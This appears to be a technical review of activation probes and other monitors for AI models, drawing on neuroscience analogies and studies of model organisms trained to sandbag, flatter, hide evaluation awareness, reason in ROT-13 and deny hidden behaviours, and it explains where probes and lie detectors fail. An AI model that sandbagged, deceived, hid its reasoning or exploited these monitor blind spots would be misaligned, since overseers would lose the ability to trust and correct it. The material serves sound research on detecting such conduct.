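A linear probe on one component's output can outperform one on the residual stream, because the residual-stream probe also picks up everything else that points in the same direction. Suppose an MLP block writes a signal of size 1 with noise of 0.5, a ratio of 2. If the rest of the stream adds unrelated variation of 2 in that direction, the ratio falls to 1/√(0.25 + 4), or about 0.49. These residual-stream probes read all layers together, so they could subtract one layer's residual stream from the next, but that recovers only the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, which the probe can't separate.

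Other comparisons found much smaller differences. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes on attention outputs identified harmful content with 90% accuracy, compared with 89% for the residual stream. On unfamiliar data, the figures were 65% and 60%. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be truthful, found a gap of at most 0.005 AUROC on two datasets, while the residual stream did better on a third. Individual heads also performed similarly to one another, which suggests that several carried the signal.

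Choosing the best head exaggerates its advantage, for the same reason as choosing the best layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) looked for signs that a model was about to give in to a user. The best head scored higher than the residual stream in every model. But some high-scoring heads were in the first layer, which mixes information between tokens only once and so could not yet represent such a decision. The paper therefore shuffled the labels many times, recorded the best head's score each time, and counted only heads that scored higher than nearly all of those results. Almost no heads in the small models met this standard.

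Attention weights can also be useful to monitor. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small models to match brackets. The position of the matching bracket was directly visible in the attention weights on all three test sets, while residual-stream probes for nesting depth and distance became less accurate on some of these sets.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out that the stored keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream and so add no information to it. They can still be convenient to read because the software already stores them. *AnchorKV* (2026) found a direction in the stored keys that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

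Stored keys and values can also hold results that the model hardly uses. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) gave models descriptions of what several boxes contained, followed by an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They then hid the descriptions from later tokens, leaving only the keys and values of the instruction, which doesn't include the name of any item. Three unmodified models identified the item now in a box at most 6% of the time. After Wu and Shomali trained a small add-on that changed only how the model read the stored values, accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%.

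The unmodified model uses this record mainly to determine where to look up the value. In one prompt, b was 18, c was 20 and the instruction was "a = b + 1". Wu and Shomali replaced the instruction's keys and values with those from "a = c + 1", and the model answered 21. The model's answer matched the replacement instruction in 64% of such prompts. A monitor could thus recover a value that the model stored but would normally look up elsewhere. The trained reader was a language model, so a linear probe might recover much less.

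### What feature dictionaries leave out

The dictionaries that researchers used to trace rhyme planning give another partial view. A sparse autoencoder's weighted sum of feature directions leaves out part of the activation h, the error e:

h = f_1 d_1 + … + f_n d_n + e.

A linear probe on an activation h computes w·h, which includes w·e, where e is the dictionary's reconstruction error. A monitor that uses only the dictionary's features omits that term. Even if the dictionary explains 99% of the variance in the activations, a property that accounts for 0.5% of the variance could lie entirely in the error.

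*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones, so enlarging the dictionary may leave a monitor with the same blind spots. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that researchers also use "dark matter" for the share of influence that passes through error terms in a circuit diagram, which isn't comparable with unexplained variance. A probe on the original activation avoids reconstruction error, but its score is harder to interpret.

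Attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams built from these features, also leave out how the model computes its attention weights. Hanna and Ameisen treated these weights as constants when they built their graphs of rhyme planning. As a result, according to *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image model, the graph shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

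In the introspection task, a graph with fixed attention weights would leave out the central step. It could show information arriving from the token after the sixth word, but not why the router heads attended to that token. Changing only those heads' attention weights was enough to change the answer.

An injection can change where a head attends by altering its query or its keys. Zou and colleagues removed each change in turn from the gate heads of Gemma 3 12B. Removing the change in the keys lowered the share of correct answers from 83.7% to 58.2%, while removing the change in the query lowered it only to 83.1%. The gate heads were therefore responding mainly to what the injection had altered at the earlier tokens.

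Each connection in an attribution graph can also run through many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which it takes more than forty heads to account for 80% of the influence between features in an ordinary model, compared with five in a model trained to use attention sparingly. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90%. With ordinary attention, a monitor that reads only five heads could miss much of the information passing between the same features.

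## Inferring a mechanism from five percent of a circuit

An attribution graph explains a language model's output through a simplified copy of the model, so the explanation can be wrong wherever the copy works differently from the original. Neuroscientists take a similar risk when they fit a simulated network to a brain recording and then study the simulation in place of the brain. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on circuits whose mechanisms they knew. They simulated "teacher" networks of 500 neurons, recorded 25 neurons from each, and fitted "student" models to the recordings. Two of the teachers did the same task in different ways. The students fitted to these two teachers both matched their recordings very well, but one had the wrong mechanism.

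### Two ways to keep a running total

The task was to add up a changing input over time. A single neuron can't do this for long, because its activity fades with a time constant τ, falling to 37% of its previous level after each interval τ. A network can hold the total for longer in at least two ways.

In a line attractor, one pattern of activity across the neurons excites itself almost strongly enough to cancel its own decay. If the strength of this self-excitation is λ, the pattern fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), which is 1,000τ when λ = 0.999. All other patterns fade quickly, so the network settles somewhere along a line of nearly stable states, and its position on the line is the running total. The tuning has to be very precise, because at λ = 0.99 the memory lasts only a tenth as long, and above 1 the activity grows without limit.

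In a feedforward chain, each pattern excites the next one rather than itself. Each pattern fades within about τ but passes its content along first, so a chain of D patterns can hold a memory for roughly D × τ. This design tolerates imprecise connections much better than self-excitation does. Each pattern can involve all the neurons, so the chain need not be visible in the wiring.

Qian and colleagues fitted each recording with a standard model that treats the recorded activity as a mixture of five hidden variables. They then computed a "line attractor score" from the model's two longest time constants:

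score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂).

The score comes from *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023), which treats values above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. At a score of 1, the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next slowest. A shorter version of the study, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (2024), reports scores of 6.67 for the student of the line attractor and 6.13 for the student of the chain. In the chain's student, the slowest pattern lasts 70 times as long as the next. The chain's true score is 0 because all its patterns have the same time constant.

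The student's size helps explain the error. A chain of five patterns could hold a memory for only about 5τ, while the recording lasted 50τ, so such a small model could produce slow activity only through self-excitation.

### One neuron that seems to excite itself

To find out where the false attractor comes from, Qian and colleagues analysed a simpler case, in which random noise drives the teacher and the recording is infinitely long. Let B be the matrix of true connections, S the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity, and P the matrix that selects the recorded neurons. The fitted connections are then

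A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹,

where ρ sets a penalty on strong connections. With ρ close to zero, and with r for recorded neurons and h for hidden ones, this becomes

A = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹.

The first term is the true connections among the recorded neurons. The second is the connections from hidden to recorded neurons, multiplied by the best linear estimate of hidden activity from recorded activity. The fit therefore attributes a hidden neuron's influence to whichever recorded neurons help predict its activity. If there are no hidden neurons, the second term disappears and A equals B.

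Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight w, there are no other connections, and both receive independent noise of equal strength. In units where neuron 2 has a variance of 1, the covariance between the neurons is w/2 and the variance of neuron 1 is 1 + w²/2. If only neuron 1 is recorded, its fitted connection to itself is

a = w × (w/2) / (1 + w²/2) = w² / (2 + w²).

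With w = 4, a is 16/18, or 8/9. The apparent time constant is τ/(1 − 8/9) = 9τ, nine times the true one, although neither neuron excites itself. In their conference slides, Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a neuron's connection to itself).

Brinkman and colleagues' formula for paths through hidden neurons would give zero here, because no path leads from neuron 1 back to itself. The false connection comes from correlation alone, and as with hidden common input, a longer recording doesn't remove it.

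A long hidden chain can produce the same effect without a strong connection. Suppose 500 neurons form a chain with connections of strength 1, and only the last neuron is recorded. The same formula gives an apparent time constant of about 25τ. If the last 25 neurons are recorded instead, the student recovers nearly all of their connections correctly as the chain becomes very long. Its one large error is to give the first recorded neuron, whose input is hidden, a self-connection close to 1, which makes the whole circuit look like a line attractor.

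A careful researcher could catch the error in the two-neuron case without any new experiment. The student matches how fast neuron 1's activity initially loses its correlation with its past, but after 3τ the true correlation is 0.18, while the student predicts 0.72. This kind of check is less likely to help with the 500-neuron circuits, where the students reproduced the recorded activity closely.

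### When the diagnosis is right

The method works much better if the teacher's connections are symmetric, meaning that any two neurons affect each other equally. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 excite each other with weight 0.9. The slowest pattern then has a true time constant of 10τ. Recording only neuron 1 gives a fitted self-connection of 0.9² = 0.81 and a time constant of 5.3τ, which underestimates the true value rather than overestimating it.

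Qian and colleagues prove that for symmetric teachers, and for a wider class called normal networks, the student's slowest pattern is never slower than the teacher's. They also prove that a symmetric line attractor remains recognisable in a small sample of neurons if it is close enough to perfect. For example, a symmetric teacher might have λ = 0.999 for one pattern, spread evenly over its neurons, and λ = 0.2 for the rest. In a student fitted to 5% of those neurons, the slow pattern has a time constant of at least 32τ, and the others have time constants of at most 1.25τ.

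This helps little when a researcher has only the recording, because they usually don't know whether the circuit is symmetric. A true line attractor would produce a high score, but a feedforward chain can produce one too.

The problem also occurs with teachers other than chains and with other fitting methods. For another family of teachers with no slow patterns, students fitted to 5% of the neurons had a false line or even a false plane of stable states. When Qian and colleagues used nonlinear teachers, some students produced self-sustaining rhythms that the teachers did not have. Four fitting methods all gave the wrong set of stable states or rhythms. Adding 200 units to the student to stand in for unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

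Recording all 500 neurons might not be enough if researchers then fit a model with too few hidden variables. They commonly use the smallest number that explains a set share of the variance. Qian and colleagues calculate that this rule would select at most two variables for their circuits, which again favours a line attractor.

The false attractor is a systematic error, so averaging over many samples of 25 neurons would not remove it. By contrast, in Dinc and colleagues' idealised calculation, a reconstruction from a few neurons can be far off in any one sample but is right on average.

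### Perturbing the circuit

Qian and colleagues recommend testing a suspected attractor by directly perturbing neural activity. In the two-neuron circuit with w = 4, a brief pulse into neuron 1 would fade to 5% of its initial size after 3τ, whereas the student predicts that 72% would remain. A single such experiment would rule out the false self-connection.

Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test of their line attractor, which they reported in a mouse brain region involved in aggression, would require perturbation. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) then perturbed specific neurons and found evidence for it, in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. So the original diagnosis may well be right, even though the score alone could not establish it. It is still unclear how precisely an experimenter must target neurons to tell a line attractor from a chain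 in a large circuit.

Perturbation can also make the recording less complete. In people with brain electrodes, stimulation saturates the electrodes at the stimulated site, so researchers have to discard those channels. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) shows that the hidden state can still be identified, up to a change of coordinates, under certain conditions. One is that the data for every set of discarded channels include periods without active stimulation.

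### A false mechanism in a fully recorded fish

A fitted model can have the wrong mechanism even when no neurons are hidden. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving patterns. They recorded all 36 units of the circuit they wanted to model, along with its sensory input. A language model then wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the activity, keeping those that predicted best.

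The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on the kinds of pattern it was trained on, but its error rose sharply on a new combination of movements. In the simulated fish, an early group of units drives a later group, whose units don't connect to one another. The program largely missed the input from the early group and relied on false connections within the later one. Qian and colleagues' student also replaced an upstream input with self-excitation, but that input was hidden, whereas the program's data included the input it missed.

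Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that listed which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The best program from this search had less than a thirtieth of the earlier error in its connections and predicted the new movements much better. The connections within the later group disappeared, as expected, because the diagram ruled them out. More impressively, the program recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths.

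They also ran the true circuit without its sensory input. The circuit falls silent without that input, so its predictions were worse than those of a baseline that used only average past activity. Someone ranking models by prediction error would have rejected the correct mechanism in this case.

### Recovering the state but not its dynamics

A model can also track a hidden state accurately while misrepresenting how it changes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre contain three hidden variables, n, m and h, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each follows a simple law:

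dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ_x(V),

where V is the voltage, x∞ the value towards which the variable moves and τ_x its time constant. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained models on simulated current and voltage alone. Once training was finished, they fitted a decoder from each model's internal state and the voltage to the true gate variables.

When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the decoder recovered m with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The voltage alone gave 0.976. Zang and colleagues then calculated how fast m would change under the model's own dynamics. At the same data points, the average R² for this rate was between 0.11 and 0.30, depending on the number of internal variables. Two versions of the true equations in altered coordinates scored 0.995 and 0.970, so the test itself did not cause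 the low scores.

Part of the explanation is that m changes quickly. An error of e in the decoded value adds an error of −e/τ_m to the rate. An error of 0.01 therefore shifts the rate by 0.1 per millisecond if the time constant τ_m is 0.1 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond if it is 5 milliseconds. The model's dynamics can also differ from the true law at the decoded value, and the two errors can add or cancel.

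In another comparison, Zang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that searches for equations, only one of which received the experimenter's commands as an input. Under new conditions, the gate variables could be decoded about equally well from both, with an R² of 0.74. But for rates of change under controlled voltage, the version with the commands scored 0.63 and the other −0.12, which is worse than guessing the average.

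### Every transistor of a microprocessor

The most extreme case of complete recording is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari console. Jonas and Kording knew all the chip's connections and could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

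Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 none did. The remaining 385 transistors were necessary for only one or two of the games. Those needed only for Donkey Kong perform simple operations that happen to matter for starting that game, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples had any direct role in setting it. A method that infers influence from how well one signal predicts another correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, where it holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components. Some of these components correctly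 reflected the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, both of which they followed closely, but they revealed little about how the chip computes.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* cites the study to support its view that interventions test causes, while understanding comes from carefully studying behaviour. This also qualifies the advice to perturb a circuit. Jonas and Kording perturbed every transistor and learned little, because they were not testing a particular account of how the chip works. The pulse into neuron 1 is informative because two specific hypotheses predict different results.

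Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers could figure out how the chip works by studying one module at a time and then combining the results with the wiring diagram. It is unclear whether this would work for a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux objected that the 6502 is about as unlike a brain as possible, according to a reader's comment on mspohr's Slashdot post *Neuroscience Can't Explain How a Microprocessor Works*.

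Jonas and Kording accept that conclusions about a chip may not carry over to brains, but they point out that the chip should be the easier case because it is small, deterministic and has only one type of transistor. They observed only games starting up, and they mostly used classic methods taught to graduate students. Their study shows that these analyses can fail even with perfect data, but it leaves open whether better analyses or experiments would also fail.

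### What detection requires

Complete recording is therefore not sufficient to explain a system, and it isn't always necessary for detecting a state. Zang and colleagues' decoders recovered a hidden gate variable from current and voltage, even though the models' dynamics were wrong. Similarly, monitoring a single wire would have been enough to tell whether the 6502 was reading or writing.

An activation monitor usually has a detection task of this kind. It can flag deception correctly even if its developer has a false theory of how the model deceives, as long as the probe has been validated on the kinds of conversation it will be used on. The theory matters more for changing the model, for example by removing the components that supposedly produce the deception. If those components only carry a copy of the information, as the newline does in Qwen3-32B's rhymes, the model may keep deceiving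 while the monitor loses its signal. Patching lets a developer test for this before making the change.

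## Probes tested with the telltale text removed

A probe can pass validation and still fail in use if the text of the test conversations revealed the behaviour. Researchers often produce examples of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) by telling the model to fail in the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that precedes a conversation. A probe that separates these runs from honest ones may be detecting an intention to fail, or only an instruction like "answer incorrectly" near the start of the text. If it detects only the instruction, a keyword search would work as well, and neither would catch a model that sandbags without being told to.

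The choice of tokens largely determines which of these a test measures. Activations on the system prompt carry the instruction almost directly, as do activations on written reasoning if the model writes "I should get this one wrong". A probe that averages over every token picks up both. This problem, called textual leakage, makes a probe perform better in testing than it would against a model that leaves no such clues.

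### Scores before and after filtering

In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval measured how much leakage affects linear probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. They tested the probes before and after filtering out revealing tokens, such as system prompts and written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely apply the same filter when they test monitors that read a model's output, so comparing those monitors with an unfiltered probe unfairly favours the probe.

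Boxo and colleagues also trained model organisms that show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. Probes did much worse on these than in the unfiltered tests.

| Behaviour | Unfiltered test | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For bias, d falls from 0.91 to 0.29. For sandbagging, it falls from 1.73 to 0.04, so the scores barely distinguish the two groups.

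Different filters leave different information behind. One kind keeps the original run and discards the probe's scores at the revealing tokens. The model still processed the instruction, and attention can copy it into the activations of the answer. Later activations contain a good deal of information about earlier tokens that a text monitor can't see, which Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built a set of tasks for testing methods that analyse a model's reasoning, call text inversion. A probe could therefore still do well after this filtering by detecting information from the system prompt in the answer's activations.

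The other kind of filter deletes the revealing text and runs the model again on the rest. The new activations can't carry any trace of the deleted text, but the model is now processing a wrong answer without the instruction that prompted it, so any intention to fail may have disappeared too.

### Other explanations for the drop

Boxo and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on textual evidence. This is plausible, but filtering can also remove the state that the probe should detect. Suppose a model works out that the answer is 17 and then decides to write 15. The decision may be easy to read from activations on the reasoning tokens, while the activation that produces "15" needs to encode only the number. Dropping the reasoning tokens then removes both the telltale words and the activations that encode the decision. A classifier given only the text of the dropped tokens would help separate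 these explanations. If it matched the probe's performance on those tokens, there would be no evidence that the probe detected anything beyond the text.

The model organisms might not have the state the probe is meant to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and not what it believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, or even that the name changes which answer is right. A detector of deliberate deception should not flag either case, so an AUROC of 0.51 could be the correct result. They also warn against labelling deception from a model's written reasoning, because all the positive examples then contain explicit talk of deception, and a probe that detects only such talk gets a perfect score.

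*Telling FIBS* may include a model organism without the belief. The paper's probe scored only 63% AUROC on a model trained to sandbag in mathematics and to deny doing so. The score rose to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* argues that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour back into the text, so leakage could explain the rise equally well.

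Changing what a model organism believes about its situation is one way to check that its trained behavior depends on that belief. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it thinks it is being tested, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. On one safety benchmark, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised this to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset where they tried this.

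Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes on the original model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and used them to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them it was no better than chance. Another probe had a median of 0.485, yet steering along its direction raised the symbol's rate on the same safety benchmark from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0.2%. A low AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model has no relevant state, because a direction can affect a behaviour even when a probe that uses it can't predict that behaviour.

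Probes sometimes work even after the telltale text is removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use more type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when a task looks like a test. They resampled the reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. A Nemotron model's use of type hints still differed by 7 percentage points between test-like and ordinary tasks. Probes trained on tasks without any coding had an AUROC of 0.81 on this model's responses and 0.71 on those of a smaller Qwen3.5 model. But the prompts still differed between the two kinds of task, so the probes may have detected traces of the prompt.

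### Reasoning in a cipher

Activations can also reveal the meaning of visible text that an ordinary reader can't understand. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Sally Ride" becomes "Fnyyl Evqr". The model still answered in English.

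Fang and Marks asked the model 50 questions about state capitals, including one about the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space. To answer that one, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California, neither of which is named in the question. To build a probe for each such concept, they ran the model on the concept's plain English name, took the activation at the last token and subtracted activations for random words. They then measured how closely the activations during the encoded reasoning aligned with the probe's direction.

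The similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed the concept. The advantage over a random control was largest around layer 20 of 80, then declined slowly. The model evidently represents an enciphered name in much the same way as the plain one.

These probes work only for concepts that an overseer thinks to look for. A second method, the logit lens, doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. It applies the model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer and reads off the most likely word. It worked best around layer 58, where it often gave the English for the word that the model was about to finish in cipher. At layer 40, the output was mostly gibberish. Fang and Marks had a small language model turn the recovered words into readable paragraphs and a larger one rate how well the paragraphs matched the true reasoning. The ratings were highest when Fang and Marks kept only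 the words that the lens gave with high confidence.

The result provides little evidence about thoughts that a model never writes down, because the names the probes responded to were in the text, encoded in ROT-13. Anyone who recognises the cipher can decode them perfectly without the activations. The activations only make the information easier to read, as decryption does for Xu and colleagues' encrypted message.

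Fang and Marks also note that their training method may have left the model's English representations largely intact. They enciphered the original model's own English reasoning and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the result. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly, and the same layers might then reveal much less.

### A text-only baseline on the same tokens

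Researchers can train a second classifier on the words alone to find out whether a probe provides information beyond what is in the text. This classifier often uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. Carmichael removed the model's output confidence from an error probe's score for the same reason.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, made this comparison for replies in which the model either gives in to a user who pushes back or keeps its earlier position. The table shows AUROCs.

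| Model and subject | Probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The probe reads the token that ends the reply. By then a sycophantic model has already written something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", so a classifier based on word counts does nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with the probe's 0.98. The probe's high score is therefore not strong evidence of an internal state on its own. The larger gap of 0.08 for Llama's opinions is more interesting.

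The baseline has to cover the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt. The probes were modestly better before the model reasoned and far better afterwards, and the paper concludes that reasoning had added information about the decision. This is probably true, but the reasoning may state the decision in plain words, and the classifier was not given that text.

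Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, avoided this problem. They had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kinds of event would follow, such as a change in a relationship. The text baselines used the story up to the exact character where the model had produced the activation, with the same split between training and test stories. The probes beat base rates at least four events ahead, but they beat both main text baselines only for the very next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (maximum 1). Without the text baselines, the study would have seemed to show that activations reveal much more of the story to come than the text does.

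Comparing a probe with a weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. Ivanova and colleagues tested whether a monitor can predict that a model is about to stop reasoning. Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2, reading the same reasoning, did worse than chance. TF-IDF, which uses only word frequencies, also did far better than GPT-5.2. The text therefore contained a signal that GPT-5.2 failed to use, and the probes' advantage over GPT-5.2 does not by itself show that the activations held information missing from the text.

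The text can also be a more reliable source for the true state of a task than the model. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to remember which files have been locked. A simple program that replays the visible history gets every lock right, but Qwen3-8B, when it had to answer without reasoning, tended to give the outdated value after a lock had changed. An overseer can therefore get the true state from the text, but still needs to ask or probe the model to learn the model's own estimate of it.

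Some probes clearly beat text baselines. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe was significantly better than TF-IDF at finding high-stakes conversations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 60% completely right, while three text classifiers got 36% to 39%. The probe had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so the wording misled it too, but less than it misled the text classifiers.

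### Positions and matched texts

Researchers should also choose token positions before they see the results. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes at 11 positions, and the median of 0.661 comes from the best combination. Selecting that combination inflates the score, and choosing each probe's layer on separate data, as they did, removes only the inflation from layer choice. One of their benchmarks also accidentally reveals the symbol through the first word of each prompt, "Answer" or "Make", which alone predicts it with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe's 0.850 on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that it detected awareness of a test.

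Matched texts can expose such clues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy. Classifiers based on word counts scored between 84% and 100%. The researchers then made the harmful requests harmless but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified at least 83% as harmless.

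The probes had evidently learned the style of the harmful requests. Training did little to push them beyond style, because no training example paired that style with harmless content. The activations may well distinguish requests about bombs from requests about bread, and a probe trained on both versions of each request might learn to do so. The strictest comparison uses identical text. If two models give the same denial, and it is true for one and false for the other, every text-only classifier must score exactly 0.5.

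## Lie detectors: the same hidden goals read in two ways

Lie detectors need to be tested on identical texts like these, but the early results came from easier tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. They trained the probe on statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

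Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method described in the original paper. The described method averages the scores within each reply and chooses a threshold that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code pooled the tokens from all the replies and chose a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

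Short replies could cause such an error. Suppose 97 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while three short replies have five tokens each and high scores. The short replies contain only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can be lower than the scores of all three short replies. The threshold then flags 3% of the replies.

### Told to lie and trained to lie

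Cooney and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They came across the calibration problem while comparing four lie detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. It reads one layer and averages over the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads one layer at the token where the model answers yes or no.
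- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. It uses only the log-probabilities of the two answers, so it needs no activations.
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation along with the model's written reasoning.

They first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

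They then trained 13 model organisms from Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours and deny them when asked. One assumes the user is a woman and tailors its advice accordingly. Another invents citations when answering questions about AI safety, and a third does badly at mathematics when the question is in English.

A trained denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so Cooney and colleagues discarded any run whose written reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief. They also tested for the belief indirectly, for example by asking the organisms to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the Qwen3.5 gender organisms acted on the intended belief 60% of the time, and the Qwen3.6 ones did so 78% of the time. Even a model that fully holds the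 belief would not reach 100%, because it can complete some of these tasks without using the belief.

The next table shows the median results in both settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
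|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retained the most signal. By AUROC, though, it did no better than the Apollo probe, so its advantage in balanced accuracy probably comes from where its threshold fell. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. A threshold that flags only 1% of honest answers lowers that to 0.54. The Apollo probe's scores therefore contained some information despite its balanced accuracy of 0.52, but too little to catch many lies at a strict threshold.

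The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only lies where the organism had written down its belief in its reasoning, which the judge reads. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers have to establish what the model believes before they can label a statement as a lie, and that already requires some way of detecting the lie.

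To find out whether training caused the decline, they gave an ordinary Qwen3.5 27B the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were at or near chance here too, so training can't be the main reason they failed on this behaviour. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened it. But the instruction also tells the model to deny what it knows, and the probe may have detected traces of that text, which would be the leakage problem again.

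The paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Did you lie?*, recommends going beyond linear probes on a single layer. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer detector reached only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models tested.

### Four probes on six layers

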